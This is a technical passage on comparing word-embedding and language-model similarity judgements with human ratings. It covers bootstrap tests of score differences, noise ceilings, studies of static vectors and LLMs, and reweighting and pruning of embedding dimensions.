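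The right quantity to test is the difference between the two scores. In each bootstrap draw, the researcher scores both models on the same people and words and subtracts one score from the other. The two scores usually rise and fall together, because some words are easy for every model, and this makes the difference more stable than either score:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2\,c_{12}\,\mathrm{SE}_1\,\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

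where *c*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between the two scores across draws. Take the models that score 0.40 and 0.35, each with a standard error of 0.05. If the scores correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.022. The gap of 0.05 is then 2.2 standard errors, and *p* is about 0.04. (Schütt and colleagues use a *t*-test whose degrees of freedom are one less than the number of people or words, whichever is smaller, which here gives 19.) Someone who treated the scores as independent would get a standard error of 0.071 and a *p* of 0.49. Overlapping error bars on a chart are therefore a poor guide to whether two models differ.

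A simpler method is to compute the difference for each person and apply a signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences are consistently above or below zero. Nili and colleagues' software uses this test by default when there are at least 12 people. The test treats only people as a sample, which is the same weakness that led to the 60% false positives.

*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that researchers consistently left out significance tests when they compared word vectors on published word-pair lists. It credits Shalaby and Zadrozny with the first systematic use of Steiger's test, which compares two correlations that share one variable. In *Mined Semantic Analysis* (2015), the test found no significant difference between scores of 0.77 and 0.76 on WordSim-353.

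*Representation Learning for Words and Entities* (2019) uses Steiger's test to calculate the smallest difference between two models' scores that would be significant. For two models that score around 0.77 on 353 word pairs, that difference is about 0.05 if their predictions correlate at 0.7, but only about 0.03 if they correlate at 0.9. Many published improvements of 0.01 or 0.02 may therefore have been noise. Steiger's test treats the pairs as independent, so it isn't suitable for a complete matrix, for which bootstrapping over words is better.

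### The noise ceiling from individual matrices

People's judgements are noisy and differ from person to person, so even a perfect model would reach only the noise ceiling, which is below 1.

When every person has judged every pair, Nili and colleagues obtain an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling. For Pearson's correlation, the derivation starts by standardising each person's cells to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the result *z<sub>k</sub>* for person *k*, and let *m* be the model's matrix, standardised in the same way. The model's average correlation with *K* people is

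$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{z_k\cdot m}{N}=\frac{\bar z\cdot m}{N}$$

so it depends on people only through their average, *z̄*. It is highest when *m* is proportional to *z̄*. No model can beat the average human matrix, whose own average correlation with the individuals is therefore a strict upper bound. If *c* is the average correlation between two people's matrices, this bound is

$$U=\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}$$

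The bound is too generous, because each person's noise is part of the average that then predicts that person. For the lower bound, the researcher correlates each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. If all pairs of people agree equally well, this gives

$$L=c\,\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{1+(K-2)c}}$$

which is too strict, because an average of 19 people is still a noisy stand-in for the truth. As the number of people grows, both bounds approach √*c*. For Spearman's correlation, the method is the same after replacing each person's cells with ranks.

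Suppose that the judgements of any two of the 20 people correlate at 0.25. The upper bound is then 0.54 and the lower bound is 0.46. If people share one underlying matrix and differ only by random noise, the true ceiling is √0.25, or 0.50. The model's score of 0.40 is 80% of that ceiling, so it is better than it looked. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports both bounds when it compares language models' vectors for picture captions with people's arrangements of the pictures.

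### Split-half reliability

In many word studies, each person judges only some of the pairs, so there are no complete individual matrices. The researcher can instead split the people at random into two halves, build a matrix from each half and correlate the two. Repeating this with many splits and averaging gives a stable value, *r*<sub>half</sub>. Each half has only half the data, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates what the correlation would be between two matrices that each had the full amount:

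$$R=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

This is the reliability of the averaged matrix, but it isn't yet the ceiling. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text affects language models' answers, gives the general relation between an observed correlation and the true one, *ρ*, when both sides are noisy:

$$r_{\text{obs}}=\rho\sqrt{R_H R_M}$$

Because human judgements are noisy, two human matrices that each have reliability *R* would correlate at only *R*, even if their true correlation *ρ* were 1. A fixed set of word vectors has no measurement noise (*R<sub>M</sub>* = 1), so a perfect model would score √*R* against one of these human matrices. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) use this square root in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* for ratings of how authentic images look, and they split 25 people into groups of 12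 and 13.

All of one person's answers should go into the same half of the split. If they appear in both halves, that person's habits will make the halves agree more, and the data will look more reliable than they are. A researcher who fills in missing cells by fitting a model to odd-one-out choices should fit it separately to each half. Even then, the ceiling may be too high, because any distortion from the fitting will probably be similar in both halves.

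### Reading a score against the right ceiling

The ceiling has to match the way the score is calculated. For the same 20 people, correlating the model with the average of their standardised matrices gives 0.75, not 0.40, because averaging removes much of the noise. (Dividing the lower score by *U* always gives the higher one, and 0.40/0.54 is about 0.75.) The average matrices of two random groups of ten would correlate at about 0.77. The Spearman–Brown formula raises this to 0.87 for all 20 people, and the square root of that, 0.93, is the ceiling for the 0.75 score.

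| Model compared with | Score | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person, then averaged | 0.40 | 0.50 | 80% |
| The averaged matrix | 0.75 | 0.93 | 80% |

The model is equally good in both rows, but someone who took the uncorrected 0.77 as the limit would conclude that the model had reached 97% of what is possible. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* uses the agreement between two random halves of its participants as an upper bound. Unless it is corrected, such a bound is too low for a model compared with the whole group.

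Word-similarity research has often used an even lower limit, the average correlation between two individual raters. This is 0.67 for SimLex-999, and *SuperSim* (2021) reports 0.67 for similarity and 0.73 for relatedness in Swedish. A model can score above this limit without surpassing people, because it is predicting the average of many ratings, which is much less noisy than one person's answers.

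*Introducing two Vietnamese Datasets for Evaluating Semantic Models of (Dis-)Similarity and Relatedness* (2018) prefers the correlation between each rater and the average, which was 0.86 on its list, compared with 0.79 between pairs of raters. This is better, but it is still a limit for predicting individuals. For *K* ratings per pair, the reliability of the average is

$$R=\frac{Kc}{1+(K-1)c}$$

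SimLex-999 has at least 40 ratings for most pairs. With *c* = 0.67, the reliability and its square root are both 0.99 to two decimal places. If the differences between raters were mostly random, a model that scored 0.76 would therefore still have plenty of room to improve, even though its score is well above the agreement between two raters.

Recent studies of words still differ in their choice of ceiling. *SCRIBE* (2026) divides its scores by the square root of the reliability of eight ratings per item. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) splits the raters of each word separately, 1,000 times, and uses the reliability itself as the ceiling, which is 0.924 for 235 abstract words. The square root would be 0.96, so the choice makes little difference there. It matters more when raters agree less, since a reliability of 0.5 has a square root of 0.71. For an older set of ratings, *SCRIBE* gives only raw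 correlations, because a split-half ceiling requires individual answers and the publishers released only averages.

A score divided by its ceiling is still uncertain, because both numbers are estimated from the same small group of people. If the ceiling estimate is too low, a model can appear to exceed 100%. Schütt and colleagues therefore test whether a model's score falls significantly below the ceiling's lower bound. If it doesn't, the data can't rule out that the model is correct, though a larger experiment might rule it out.

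Using 40 people instead of 20 would raise the ceiling for the averaged matrix from 0.93 to 0.96. The ceiling for predicting individuals would stay at 0.50, though its upper and lower bounds would move closer together. Raising this second ceiling would take a better task or more judgements of each pair from each person.

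## How closely word models match human judgements

Static word vectors that have not been fitted to human data can have correlations with human ratings anywhere from almost zero to about 0.75. The correlation depends heavily on which relation people rated and which word pairs they saw.

### Similarity, relatedness and other relations

In *Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range*, Brown, Yee and colleagues tested eight kinds of static model on 19 sets of human ratings. They trained all the models on the same 1.9 billion words from Wikipedia and film subtitles. One kind was a PPMI count model, another was GloVe, and the other six came from word2vec's two programs, Skip-gram and CBOW. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from a word, while CBOW predicts a word from its surroundings. Each program learns an input vector and an output vector for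 every word, and the researchers tested each of these and their average. Varying the settings gave 84 working models. The researchers scored each model by the Spearman correlation between its cosines and people's ratings.

| What people rated | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of nouns (WordSim-353) | journey, voyage | Near 0.75 |
| Similarity of typical use | bed, cot | Near 0.75 |
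| Similarity of nouns (SimLex-999) | cup, mug | Near 0.5 |
| Similarity of verbs (SimVerb-3500) | reply, respond | 0.35 |
| Similarity of verbs (SimLex-999) | make, build | 0.30 |
| Similarity of shape | softball, grapefruit | Up to about 0.25 |

The verb scores are for the Skip-gram model that did best overall. The others show the level that the better models reached.

The first and third rows both concern similarity between nouns, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.5 comes mostly from the word pairs in each list. For WordSim-353, the study used 203 pairs selected by other researchers, of which about 100 are unrelated pairs included for contrast, such as "king" and "cabbage". A model can do well by separating these from similar pairs like "journey" and "voyage". SimLex-999 has few such easy pairs, and words that are related but not similar, like "meat" and "sandwich", have low scores in it. The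 noise ceiling for SimLex-999 is about 0.99, so a score of 0.5 leaves a lot unexplained.

Unreliable ratings don't explain the low scores for verbs either. The two verb lists share 170 pairs, and the human ratings of those pairs correlate at 0.91 between the lists. Part of the problem is verbs like "make" and "get", which often add little meaning, as in "she made a comment". People who compare "make" with "build" can ignore such uses, but a static vector combines all of a verb's uses. Removing pairs that contain any of six such verbs raised the score from 0.30 to 0.39 on SimLex-999, but only from 0.35 to 0.37 on the much longer SimVerb-3500.

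Most models did slightly worse on the related pairs in WordSim-353, such as "closet" and "clothes", than on the similar ones. The best model also depended on the relation. Skip-gram did best on similarity, while GloVe took the top ten places on relatedness and on relations within events, such as "arrest" and "criminal" or "knife" and "chef". Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because GloVe adds a word's two vectors together. If *w* is one of a word's vectors and *c* is the other, then for words *a* and *b*

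$$(w_a+c_a)\cdot(w_b+c_b)=(w_a\cdot w_b+c_a\cdot c_b)+(w_a\cdot c_b+c_a\cdot w_b)$$

The first bracket is large when the two words can replace each other, as "cup" and "mug" can, and the second when they occur near each other, as "cup" and "coffee" do. Averaging Skip-gram's two vectors brings in the same terms, and this improved the scores on event relations, but GloVe still did better. GloVe models with only two context words on each side beat other models with 13, although the researchers had expected wide context windows to help with such relations.

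All the models matched human ratings poorly for pairs made up of an event and something found at it. People rated "food" as very likely at a birthday party, but most models gave "birthday" and "food" a low cosine. The raters judged only how likely food is at a birthday, but cosine is the same in both directions, and food hardly suggests a birthday. They also rated most of the pairs in this set highly, which left little variation for any model to predict.

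Human ratings also depend on the instructions, while the cosine between two word vectors is fixed. When people rated how likely two things were to be the same colour, "puck" and "spider" scored high, but people asked how similar they are would presumably rate them low. Brown and colleagues conclude that the choice of items and instructions can affect a result more than the choice of model. Earlier work that they review supports this. Kacmajor and Kelleher found that models were generally worse at thematic relations than at similarity, using words that people had produced in response to other words, such as "leash" for "dog". But on ratings of how well a noun fits a verb, GloVe did about as well as on the SimLex-999 nouns.

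### Ten animals and ten vehicles

Pair lists cover only part of a dissimilarity matrix. In *Context Matters*, Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2022) used two small but complete matrices, one for ten animals (including "bear", "duck" and "whale") and one for ten vehicles (including "bicycle", "rocket" and "truck"). They tested whether vectors trained only on text about one subject would match human judgements better than vectors trained on text about all subjects.

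People saw pairs of pictures and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. In a pilot with the animals, ratings of pictures and ratings of words correlated at 0.95, so using pictures instead of words probably made little difference. After exclusions, 44 people had rated all 45 pairs of animals and 49 had rated all 45 pairs of vehicles.

The researchers trained word2vec separately on Wikipedia articles about animals (the "nature" text) and on articles about transport and travel. They trained other versions on both sets together, on all of Wikipedia and on a random sample of it. They also tested ready-made GloVe and BERT vectors. The last model in this table uses no text. Other researchers fitted it to about 1.5 million odd-one-out choices people made among a wide range of objects. The scores are Pearson correlations with the average human ratings.

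| Model | Training data | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, nature | 70 million words | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| word2vec, transport | 50 million words | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| word2vec, both subjects | 120 million words | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| word2vec, sample of Wikipedia | 60 million words | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| word2vec, all of Wikipedia | 2 billion words | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| GloVe | 42 billion words | 0.21 | 0.51 |
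| BERT | 3 billion words | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Odd-one-out model | 1.5 million human choices | 0.41 | 0.58 |

Adding the transport articles to the nature articles lowered the score for animals from 0.71 to 0.53, so the subject of the text mattered far more than the amount. Iordan and colleagues interpret this as an effect of context, in that people attend to what matters about animals both when they compare them and when they write about them. Ambiguity may be a simpler contributing cause, since "bear", "duck" and "seal" have other common meanings that are rare in text about animals. The researchers note that the animal words tend to have more meanings than the vehicle words, which may partly explain why most models did better on vehicles.

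The researchers chose the window size and vector length that worked best for the model trained on all of Wikipedia, which put the specialised models at a disadvantage. They also used uncorrected cosines from BERT's last layer, which is usually a poor choice, so 0.42 may understate what BERT's vectors contain.

Ten words give only 45 pairs, and each word appears in nine of them. The margins of error in the study are mostly below 0.01, which is far too narrow if the aim is to generalise to other animals or vehicles. Even with 45 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.71 would have a standard error of about 0.07. The researchers also resampled pairs rather than words, which ignores the dependence between pairs that share a word. The difference between 0.71 and 0.15 for animals is still too large to dismiss, but the difference between 0.71 for the transport model and 0.67 for BERT is much less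 certain. If those last two scores correlated at 0.9 across samples, the gap between them would be only a little over one standard error.

#### Ratings of single features

In a second experiment, people rated the same animals and vehicles on single features, such as size, speed and dangerousness, with 12 features for each domain. To get a rating from word vectors, the researchers drew a line through the semantic space. For an animal's size, they subtracted each of the vectors for "bird", "rabbit" and "rat" from each of those for "lion", "giraffe" and "elephant". They averaged the nine differences to get a direction *f*, and the predicted size of an animal with vector *v* is then

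$$\text{size}(v)=\frac{f\cdot v}{\lVert f\rVert}$$

An earlier method drew the line between adjectives, such as "tiny" and "huge". Lines between animals or vehicles predicted people's ratings better for 18 of the 24 features and tied for five. With these lines, the nature vectors predicted size at 0.93, compared with 0.60 for vectors from all of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia vectors predicted cuteness better, at 0.77 compared with 0.55. Each correlation is based on ten objects, so it has to reach about 0.63 to be significant, and many didn't. Overall, though, the specialised vectors did best on 13 features and tied for best on another nine.

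The results also show that vectors can contain information that their cosines don't reflect. The researchers described each object by its 12 predicted features and used regression to learn a weight for each feature. They tested the weights on pairs that included an object left out of the fitting. This method raised the best scores to 0.75 for animals and 0.78 for vehicles, and also improved the scores of the vectors trained on all of Wikipedia.

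Iordan and colleagues report that these best scores reach 92% and 90% of the reliability between raters. These percentages probably make the models look closer to the limit than they were. The study kept only participants whose ratings correlated at 0.5 or more with the rest of the group. Even if every participant had correlated at only 0.5, the average of 44 people's ratings would have a noise ceiling of about 0.97. The models predicted that average, so a score of 0.75 is at most about 77% of the ceiling.

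### Text, behaviour and brain data

Different kinds of human judgement don't all produce the same geometry. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (Hussain, Mata and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 semantic spaces. Ten came from text models such as GloVe and fastText. Ten came from behaviour, including free associations, odd-one-out choices and ratings of how strongly a word involves each of the senses. The other six came from brain scans, electrical recordings and eye movements collected while people read or listened to sentences.

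The RSA score for a pair of spaces is the Spearman correlation between their cosine matrices, each built from the words that both spaces contain. This table gives the average scores within and between the three types of space.

| | Text | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Behaviour | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Brain | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The spaces clustered by type of data much more than by the algorithm that produced them. Among the three closest neighbours of each text space, 97% were also text spaces. The share of neighbours of the same type was 93% for behaviour spaces and 50% for brain spaces. Hussain and colleagues conclude that text and behaviour capture different information.

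The averages are weaker evidence for this than the nearest neighbours are. On average, two behaviour spaces agreed with each other at 0.22, barely more than a behaviour space agreed with a text space. Five of the ten behaviour spaces came from free associations, and three of those five came from the same collection, so it isn't surprising that behaviour spaces had close neighbours of their own kind. Several text spaces also shared a source, either Wikipedia or Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

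Noise also lowers all these scores. For a rough correction, suppose that the spaces of one type are noisy copies of a single geometry, so that the average score within a type is its reliability. The correlation between text and behaviour without noise would then be

$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.41\times0.22}}=0.67$$

This is too simple, because ratings of sensory experience and free associations measure different things. But it shows that an average of 0.20 between text and behaviour doesn't mean they have little in common.

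#### What each space contains

RSA measures how similar two spaces are, but not how their content differs. To examine that, Hussain and colleagues used a method they call representational content analysis. They collected 292 word norms, which are measurements of single words, such as how pleasant a word is or how early people learn it. For each space and each norm, they fitted a regression that predicted the norm from the word vectors, then tested it on held-out words. They scored each regression by *R*², the share of the variation in the norm that the vectors predict. The scores for all the norms form a profile of what a space contains.

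The median *R*² was 0.38 for text, 0.22 for behaviour and −0.04 for the brain data. A negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. The brain data covered few words, were noisy and came from people processing whole sentences, so the negative value isn't good evidence that the brain lacks the information.

The best behaviour space predicted several norms related to feeling and action better than the best text space did. Its *R*² was 0.15 higher for dominance (how much control people feel they have over the thing named), 0.08 higher for arousal and 0.07 higher for pleasantness. The best text space had an *R*² 0.27 higher for both the age at which people learn a word and its part of speech. The behaviour spaces achieved these results with far less data. The largest collection of free associations has about 3.6 million responses, while text models learn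 from billions of words.

These comparisons used different numbers of words for different spaces. In a fairer test, the researchers limited every space to the same words, then compared a combination of two text spaces with a combination of one text space and one behaviour space. Adding behaviour improved the prediction of dominance by 0.08, arousal by 0.07 and pleasantness by 0.05, with smaller gains for social and moral content. It helped more than adding a second text space for 11 of 27 categories of norms. Free associations therefore capture some emotional meaning that these text models miss.

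A high *R*² doesn't guarantee a high RSA score, because cosine similarity uses every dimension. A word-vector space may contain most of what people know about how pleasant words are while its distances mainly reflect other properties.

*The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) built word vectors from German free associations and compared their cosine similarities with six sets of human relatedness ratings. The association vectors predicted the ratings more accurately than models trained on far more text, including recent transformers. Free association mostly brings up related words, which gives these vectors an advantage in predicting relatedness. The result might differ for ratings of strict similarity.

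### Large language models

The text spaces in Hussain and colleagues' study all came from older methods that give each word a single vector. Much of the recent evidence on large language models comes from their answers to questions about words. Early results suggested fast progress, as GPT-4's ratings matched people's much better than GPT-3.5's did in Ogg and Wolmetz's study. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study from the same period in which Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices among 1,854 objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model that also handles images. They fitted a 66-dimensional space to each set of choices and found that the models' spaces agreed strongly with the human one. The language models in both studies are now several generations old.

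In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied why some models match human judgements better than others. They tested 77 openly available models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 128 concrete objects such as "lion" and "banjo". They gave each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?" For each model, they then placed the 128 words in a 30-dimensional space so that the distances between words fitted the model's answers.

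The human space came from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. The researchers rotated and scaled a model's space to fit the human space, then measured how much of the variance in the human space it explained. This was their main score. RSA scores correlated highly with it, so the conclusions should also hold for RSA.

Models trained to follow instructions matched people significantly better than models trained only to predict text. The number of parameters had little effect on the match. Studdiford and colleagues found the same pattern with 213 emotion words.

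Both findings need careful interpretation. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may have equally good word vectors but answer badly because it mishandles the question. Its answers will then be noisier and the fitted space less like the human one. The finding about size comes from a regression that also included the widths of the models' internal layers, some of which were among the best predictors. Larger models usually have wider layers, so part of any benefit of size may have been counted as an effect of width. The study gives good evidence that parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well a model will match people, but it doesn't show that larger models are no better.

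Two studies from 2026 also disagree about the effect of model size. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* compared five models with 20 people who rated the same Mandarin words on dimensions such as time and emotion. Larger models organised the dimensions more as people did, and GPT-3.5 came last, behind DeepSeek-V3 and three versions of GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 was also the oldest, so its low score may reflect its training as much as its size. The models differed from people most on animacy, emotion and socialness. This fits Hussain and colleagues' finding that text lacks some emotional and social information, although they measured this very differently.

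*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* found that size had almost no effect on RSA scores in three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters. The models came from three successive generations, so being newer didn't help much either. The items were sentences, many of them sarcastic or idiomatic, rated on 40 questions, so the result may not apply to single words. RSA scores generally rose when the researchers told models to keep to the scale and justify each rating in one sentence.

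Later models match people better than GPT-3.5 did, and training to follow instructions helps when models have to answer questions. Beyond that, larger models do not consistently do better. There is less evidence on internal word vectors, but the German association study suggests that even transformers can do worse than vectors built from human responses. The newest OpenAI model in these comparisons is GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so the results may understate how well current models judge words.

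### Why scores from different word sets can't be ranked together

A model that scores 0.75 on WordSim-353 is not necessarily better than one that scores 0.15 on Iordan and colleagues' animals. The animals are all of one kind, so a model has to get the finer distinctions right. On a varied list like WordSim-353, a model can also raise its score by separating broad categories.

The size of this effect is easy to work out when the pairs fall into two groups, those of the same kind and those that mix kinds. Let *b<sub>H</sub>* be the share of the variation in the human matrix that comes from the difference between the two groups' averages, and *b<sub>M</sub>* the same share in the model's matrix. Let *w* be the correlation that remains after subtracting each group's average from its cells. If both people and the model put same-kind pairs closer together on average, Pearson's correlation over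 all the pairs is

$$r=\sqrt{b_H b_M}+w\sqrt{(1-b_H)(1-b_M)}$$

Suppose a researcher combines the ten animals and ten vehicles into one list, which has 90 pairs of the same kind and 100 pairs that mix an animal with a vehicle. If the split between animals and vehicles accounts for 60% of the variation in both matrices and *w* is only 0.15, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.66. A much better model, with a *w* of 0.71, would score 0.88. Combining the lists would make the first model look good and shrink the gap between the two from 0.56 to 0.22 without changing either model's vectors.

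Dividing each score by its noise ceiling doesn't solve this. Even if the ceiling were near 1 on both lists, the scores would still depend on how much of the variation comes from easy distinctions.

A low score can come from a mismatch between two tasks, even when both measure human judgements. The odd-one-out model in Iordan and colleagues' study came entirely from human choices, yet it correlated with people's ratings of the ten animals at only 0.41, about the same as BERT. The people making those choices compared many kinds of objects. In most triplets with two animals, the third object was probably not an animal, so the choices gave little information about which animals are most alike.

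Differences in method add to the problem. Brown and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, while Iordan and colleagues used Pearson's. Studies also differ in whether they compare a model with the average of many people's judgements or with each person's separately. The safest comparisons are between models tested on the same words, against the same people's judgements and with the same comparator, as in each column of the table of animals and vehicles. If one model beats another in this way on several sets of words, there is good reason to think it matches people better in general.

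## Fitting the model's dimensions to human judgements

Reweighting means stretching or shrinking a model's dimensions to fit human judgements before comparing the two matrices. This helps show whether a model with a low RSA score lacks the information people use or only weights it differently.

### Giving each dimension its own weight

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared Euclidean distance between two words is the sum of their squared differences on each dimension. Reweighting multiplies each term of the sum by a weight:

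$$D^2_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{d}w_k\,(v_{ik}-v_{jk})^2,\qquad w_k\ge 0$$

Here *v<sub>ik</sub>* is the entry for word *i* on dimension *k*. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary squared distance. A weight of 4 has the same effect as doubling every word's entry on that dimension. On average over all pairs, a dimension adds twice its variance to the unweighted squared distance, so a dimension with a quarter of another's standard deviation adds a sixteenth as much.

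Suppose a model has two dimensions, size and danger, and gives "rabbit" the vector (0, 0), "snake" (0, 1), "cow" (4, 0) and "tiger" (4, 1). The human dissimilarities in this table are invented and reflect danger more than size.

| Pair | Size term | Danger term | Equal weights | Human | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit, snake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6.5 |
| cow, tiger | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
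| rabbit, cow | 16 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 2.5 |
| snake, tiger | 16 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 2.5 |
| rabbit, tiger | 16 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| snake, cow | 16 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 9 |

With equal weights on size and danger, Pearson's correlation between the model and the human judgements is −0.08, because differences in size outweigh differences in danger. With a weight of 0.156 for size and 6.5 for danger, the correlation is 0.99. Linear regression is enough to find these weights because the matrix of squared distances, unlike that of unsquared distances, is a weighted sum of one matrix per dimension.

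Training does not determine how a semantic space is stretched, so there is no particular reason to weight its dimensions equally. Standardising the dimensions, which Timkey and van Schijndel found useful for transformers, is a form of reweighting that uses no human data, with each weight equal to 1 divided by the dimension's variance.

One weight per dimension can stretch a space only along its existing axes, and the axes of word vectors are arbitrary. If danger runs diagonally across many axes, no set of such weights can isolate it. A more flexible version replaces the weights with a matrix *M* that can stretch the space in any direction:

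$$D^2_{ij}=(v_i-v_j)^{\top}M\,(v_i-v_j)$$

For vectors of 300 numbers, this raises the number of values to fit from 300 to 45,150.

### Testing on words left out of the fitting

The correlation of 0.99 in the example is not evidence that the model is good. The six pairs fall into three groups, and a regression with two weights and a constant can match any three group averages. Real data can have the same problem. Twenty words have only 190 pairs, so a regression with 300 unrestricted weights could reproduce any set of judgements exactly, including random ones.

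Iordan, Ellis and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Ratings and Empirical Dimension-Specific Similarity Explain Distinct Aspects of Semantic Similarity*, had people rate ten animals on 12 features, such as size and furriness. Differences on these features explained 12% of the variance in people's similarity ratings when the features were weighted equally and 42% when the weights were fitted. The study did not test the fitted weights on animals left out of the fitting. Twelve meaningless predictors would explain about 27% of the variance across 45 independent pairs on average, so part of the improvement may come from the fitting itself.

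There are two standard safeguards. One is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The other is to test the weights on judgements that played no part in the fitting. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, used both with photographs. For each of six sets of 120 images, people rated all 7,140 pairs. The researchers took each image's vector *f* from a vision network and fitted the weights to the similarity ratings *s* by minimising

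$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(s_{ij}-\sum_k w_k f_{ik}f_{jk}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_k w_k^2$$

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. This is the similarity version of reweighting, with products in place of squared differences. The following table gives the share of the variance in people's ratings that the best network explained.

| Images | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new pairs | Fitted weights, new images |
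|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Cars | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

In the test on new pairs, the weights could be fitted to other pairs containing the same images. The stricter test on new images excluded every pair containing a test image from the fitting. On average, only about two fifths of the improvement remained in the stricter test. Each image appears in 119 pairs, so the weights can capture its peculiarities without capturing anything that applies to other images.

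Peterson and colleagues also fitted weights to shuffled features, which never explained more than 1% of the variance in held-out pairs. This shows that the method doesn't find patterns in noise, but it doesn't rule out learning about particular images, because shuffling destroys that information too. For words, the strict test is to hold out all the pairs that contain a given word.

### Richie and Bhatia's comparison of word vectors

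In *Similarity Judgment Within and Across Categories*, Richie and Bhatia (2021) report the broadest test of reweighting for words. They collected ratings from 365 people for words in eight categories of about 20 to 30 words each: furniture, clothing, birds, vegetables, sports, vehicles, fruits and professions. People rated only pairs from the same category, so a model couldn't score well just by separating birds from furniture.

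Richie and Bhatia combined nine kinds of vector with seven similarity metrics, each with and without fitted weights, giving 126 combinations. Without weights, cosine and Pearson's correlation were the best metrics overall. Vectors built from free associations often did better than vectors built from text, even text vectors that other researchers had specialised for similarity. This fits the German association study, though that study tested relatedness.

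Fitting weights separately for each category gave substantially better predictions for every kind of vector and every metric. According to Zemla and Castro's *Fine-tuning Semantic Vectors With Semantic Fluency Data*, the procedure used regression on the products of the two words' entries and tested the weights on pairs left out of the fitting. Peterson and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement would be smaller for words not used in the fitting.

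Weights fitted to one category did not work well for others. Richie and Bhatia took this as a sign of strong context effects, in which people attend to different properties when comparing birds than when comparing professions. This is plausible, since taste matters for fruit and hardly at all for professions. But weights could also fail to transfer if people attended to the same properties for every category. Thirty fruits vary along only some of the directions in a 300-dimensional space, so their ratings provide little information about the right weights for the other directions.

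Peterson and colleagues gave this second explanation for their images, where weights also transferred poorly. Weights fitted to animals explained 11% of the variance for fruits, compared with 27% for equal weights. When the researchers instead fitted one set of weights to five image sets and tested it on the sixth, they reported that it explained between 53% and 63% of the variance. If broader training data can produce weights that work on a new category, the failures to transfer between single categories are weaker evidence about context. However, the reported figure for fruits is 63%, higher than the 53% from weights fitted to fruits themselves, which is surprising enough to need replication.

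### Pruning

Pruning is a cruder form of reweighting in which every weight is either 0 or 1. Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023) applied it to 300-dimensional GloVe vectors in *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, using Richie and Bhatia's ratings. They preferred pruning to fitted weights partly because fitted weights apply to the products of two words' entries, not to the entries themselves. If some of these weights are negative, rescaling the dimensions can't reproduce their effect, so there are no adjusted word vectors to examine.

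Their procedure has three steps:

1. Remove each dimension in turn and record how much the Spearman correlation with the human matrix falls.
2. Rank the dimensions by this fall, with the largest first.
3. Starting from an empty set, add the dimensions back in that order and keep the set that gives the highest correlation.

They repeated this once for each word, leaving all of its pairs out of the pruning and then using the pruned vectors to predict the human judgements of those pairs. This is a strict test because the pruning uses no judgements involving the left-out word. The table gives the average correlation for the left-out words.

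| Category | All 300 dimensions | Pruned | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.46 | 0.63 | 121 |
| Clothing | 0.37 | 0.52 | 84 |
| Vegetables | 0.30 | 0.45 | 58 |
| Sports | 0.40 | 0.52 | 101 |
| Vehicles | 0.66 | 0.74 | 131 |
| Fruit | 0.38 | 0.42 | 88 |
| Birds | 0.20 | 0.37 | 58 |
| Professions | 0.45 | 0.57 | 102 |

The average across the eight categories rises from 0.40 to 0.53, and the improvement is significant for every category except fruit. GloVe's vectors therefore contain more of the information people use to compare these words than the plain distances between the vectors reflect, and discarding dimensions alone reveals some of it.

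The fitting kept different dimensions for different categories. None of the 300 dimensions was kept in seven or more categories, and 220 were kept in three or fewer. Flechas Manrique and colleagues conclude that there is no common core. But randomly chosen sets of dimensions, of the same sizes as those in the table, would give similar numbers, with about 237 dimensions kept in three or fewer categories. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence that people use different properties for each category, especially since GloVe's axes are arbitrary.

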